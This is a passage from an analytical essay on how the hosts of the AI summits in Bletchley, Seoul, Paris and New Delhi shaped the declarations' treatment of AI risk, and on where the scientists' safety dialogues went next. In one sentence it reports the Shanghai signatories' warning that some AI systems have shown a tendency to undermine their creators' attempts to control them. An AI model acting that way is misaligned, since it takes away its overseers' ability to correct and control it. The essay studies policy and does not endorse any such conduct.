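Britain shared the chair of the Seoul summit with South Korea. Velasco notes in *The AI Summit Series* that Bletchley focused only on the safety of advanced AI, while Seoul added innovation and inclusivity as core themes. The governments invited, the format, the US president and the British prime minister had not changed in the six months since Bletchley, so the new themes may well have come from the new co-host. The warning about severe risks stayed in the text while Britain was still co-hosting.

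This fits the host explanation, though not perfectly. South Korea may have wanted the work on thresholds as much as Britain did, and it hosted no summit alone that we could use for comparison. The change of host also doesn't explain why ministers in Seoul described the dangers in more detail than governments had at Bletchley. The company commitments, which Britain and South Korea were arranging at the same time, better explain at least the passages on thresholds.

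Paris more closely fits the idea that the host decides what a summit says, because the statement matched the plans France had made by the previous July. India's influence as co-chair is harder to judge, since the main themes were already in the French programme.

The signatures also support the view that the host shapes the declaration. Twenty-six of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". Only Nigeria and Turkey are missing from the list published with the text. Some of the 26 may have changed their minds, but it is more likely that many never felt strongly and simply signed the host's text. A host's power over the text therefore depends partly on how little the other countries care about what it omits.

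### The New Delhi declaration

India was the first country in the global South to host the summit. It wanted to turn the discussion towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Delegates from more than 100 countries attended. Observers expected the declaration on Friday, 20 February 2026, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

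The declaration is structured around the Indian programme, with a section on each of the summit's seven pillars, or "chakras": access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. In most sections, the signatories describe what AI could do and then "take note of" a charter, playbook or platform. In the text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), the word "voluntary" occurs ten times, while "safety" and "frontier" do not occur.

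The "Secure and Trusted AI" section comes closest to the scientists' concerns. In it, the signatories say it is important to better understand "the potential security aspects", but they don't explain what these are. They also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation.

Of the scientists' twelve requests, the New Delhi declaration clearly meets only the last, on sharing the benefits of AI. Whether it partly meets the request on verification research is debatable. The signatories recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, which might be of some use for that research, but the tools that earned the Bletchley Declaration a "partial" were specifically for safety testing. The other ten requests are absent, including two that the Paris signatories had partly met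 by supporting a UN dialogue and looking forward to further summits.

The New Delhi declaration does not name the International AI Safety Report either. According to the press release for the report's second edition (International AI Safety Report, 2026), its findings would inform discussions in New Delhi. In Paris, the drafters may have preferred to mention the planned UN panel instead. That can't explain the omission in New Delhi, because the declaration there leaves out the UN panel too.

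Counts of the endorsements vary, as they did in Paris. The Indian state broadcaster reported 88 on the evening of 21 February (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, gives 91 in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The list published with the declaration has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia and France.

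The companies also promised less than they had in Seoul. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve tests in different languages and settings. They did not repeat the Seoul promise to hold back models whose risks were too high. This comparison makes the Seoul summit look slightly more successful than it was, because several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised there, according to IAPS.

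As in Paris, people could work on safety around the summit, but little of that work reached the declaration. India's technology ministry gave official status to a preparatory meeting in New Delhi called "Science, Safety and Society", which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) organised with two Indian research institutes. The international network of AI institutes, which includes the British and American ones, planned to meet at the summit to discuss how to evaluate AI models. It had just agreed on some principles for this, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

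### What else had changed

The new American administration is the most obvious alternative to the host as an explanation for the differences between summit texts. It took office too late to cause France's change of agenda, but it may well have affected the New Delhi text. By then the US government explicitly rejected global governance of AI, and Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, argued for faster adoption with less bureaucracy and central control. Even a host as worried about extreme risk as Sunak's government would have struggled to get American agreement to the Seoul thresholds.

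The wording of the New Delhi declaration supports the same conclusion. Before the summit, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, described India's approach as focused on inclusion. Yet the word "inclusive" does not appear in the declaration, and the body of the text does not use "sustainable" or "governance" or refer to the UN. France had kept "inclusive", "sustainable" and the UN in its text despite reported American objections. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which omits all three.

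This could be a coincidence, and only the earlier drafts could show whether India removed the words or never included them. But it suggests that a host that badly wants a particular country's signature may give up some of its preferred wording to get it. If so, the host's preferences don't fully explain the New Delhi text, because Washington also had some control over it.

The growing number of signatories may be another cause. In Paris, 12 of the 57 countries had no connection with the earlier texts on risk, compared with 38 of 87 in New Delhi, including Russia, Iran, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Many of these countries have more reason to ask for computing power and training than for limits on models they do not build.

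Some evidence suggests that governments in general have such priorities. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in 2026, organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A text that needs the support of more governments might therefore put less emphasis on safety, whoever hosts the summit. But the hosts also chose the size of their summits, so the longer guest list in Paris partly reflected French priorities.

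A government competing for investment has a reason not to dwell on catastrophic harm. Like France, India used its summit to announce investments, with pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for technology start-ups. But South Korea also had large AI companies to promote, such as Samsung and Naver, and it co-hosted the summit that gave the most detailed account of severe risks. Competition may explain why France and India wanted a different kind of summit, which makes it more a cause of the hosts' priorities than an alternative to the view that hosts shape what summits say.

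Britain's government also changed in July 2024, when Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives. Labour complained that the Paris statement did too little on national security, but a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which barely touches the subject. One clear difference is that the United States signed this time. It is therefore far from certain that Labour would have produced a declaration like Bletchley's if it had hosted in 2025 or 2026. The host explanation works better for Sunak's government than for Britain in general.

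### Why four summits cannot settle it

Four cases are too few to separate these causes. In the nine months between Seoul and Paris, the host, the number of guests, the American president and the British government all changed. Any of these changes, or several together, could explain the missing risk language. New Delhi doesn't help much, because it had the same American and British governments as Paris and even more guests. India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, so the two cases aren't fully independent.

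The warning about severe risks appeared in the statements from both Bletchley and Seoul, the two most similar summits, so comparing them can't show why it later disappeared.

Comparing Seoul with France's plans from the same months is more helpful. France dropped "safety" from the summit's name while Biden and Sunak were still in office, so neither the American election nor the change of government in London can have started the shift away from safety. The larger guest list could still be a cause, because France wanted to broaden the summit and its agenda at the same time.

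The comparison also concerns what France planned, which is not quite the same as what it could have persuaded others to sign. A French government that cared about thresholds might still not have persuaded Washington to accept them in January 2025. This remains untested, because no summit has combined some ninety guests, a hostile American government and a host determined to discuss extreme risks.

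### Where the scientists took their requests next

The scientists held their fourth dialogue in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened there the next day.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, lists the Shanghai statement's three requests: proof of safety from developers, global red lines that others can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. None is about the summits, which the Venice signatories had asked states to continue. The Shanghai signatories also warned that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

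As in Beijing, the scientists then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Two of the signatories worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises the government and helps write technical standards. This gave the statement a more direct route into Chinese policy than a declaration for 87 countries had.

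The London dialogue took place from 17 to 19 April 2026, two months after the New Delhi summit. Its signatories told states that the leading AI powers, "the US and China in particular", had a special responsibility to coordinate. They asked governments for legally agreed thresholds for testing models and delaying their release. They also asked them to protect critical infrastructure, share information across borders on AI-enabled attacks and require screening of synthetic DNA orders. In the full text, published by Tsinghua University, they suggested working with Interpol but did not mention the AI summits.

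Some of the scientists have stayed involved in the summit series as individuals. Stuart Russell spoke at a safety event during the New Delhi summit, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Bengio was still proposing reforms in July 2026. The Oxford institute that ran the preparatory meeting in New Delhi also co-hosted the London dialogue.

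Still, the joint statements no longer seem to depend on the summits. After Paris the scientists had reason to doubt that the next host would take up their requests. The subject they chose in London may also have made a summit less necessary, because only a few countries have companies whose models could carry out the most serious cyberattacks, and those countries can negotiate without the other eighty.

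### The next hosts

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair it and host the 2028 summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). Announcing hosts this far ahead is close to what Velasco and her colleagues recommended, and the shared chair could help one summit build on another. Switzerland would not have been eligible under their plan, though, because it was not in the core group from which they wanted to choose hosts.

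The Swiss government's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and it has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. One of its two priorities is prosperity for all. The other, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, is the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The word "safe" is therefore back in a host's plans, although neither priority mentions weapons or loss of control.

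If hosts matter as much as the first four summits suggest, the Geneva text will probably contain a general passage on safety and little about extreme risks. A specific warning about those risks that Switzerland had not planned would be evidence that other governments can get them back into the text when they want to.
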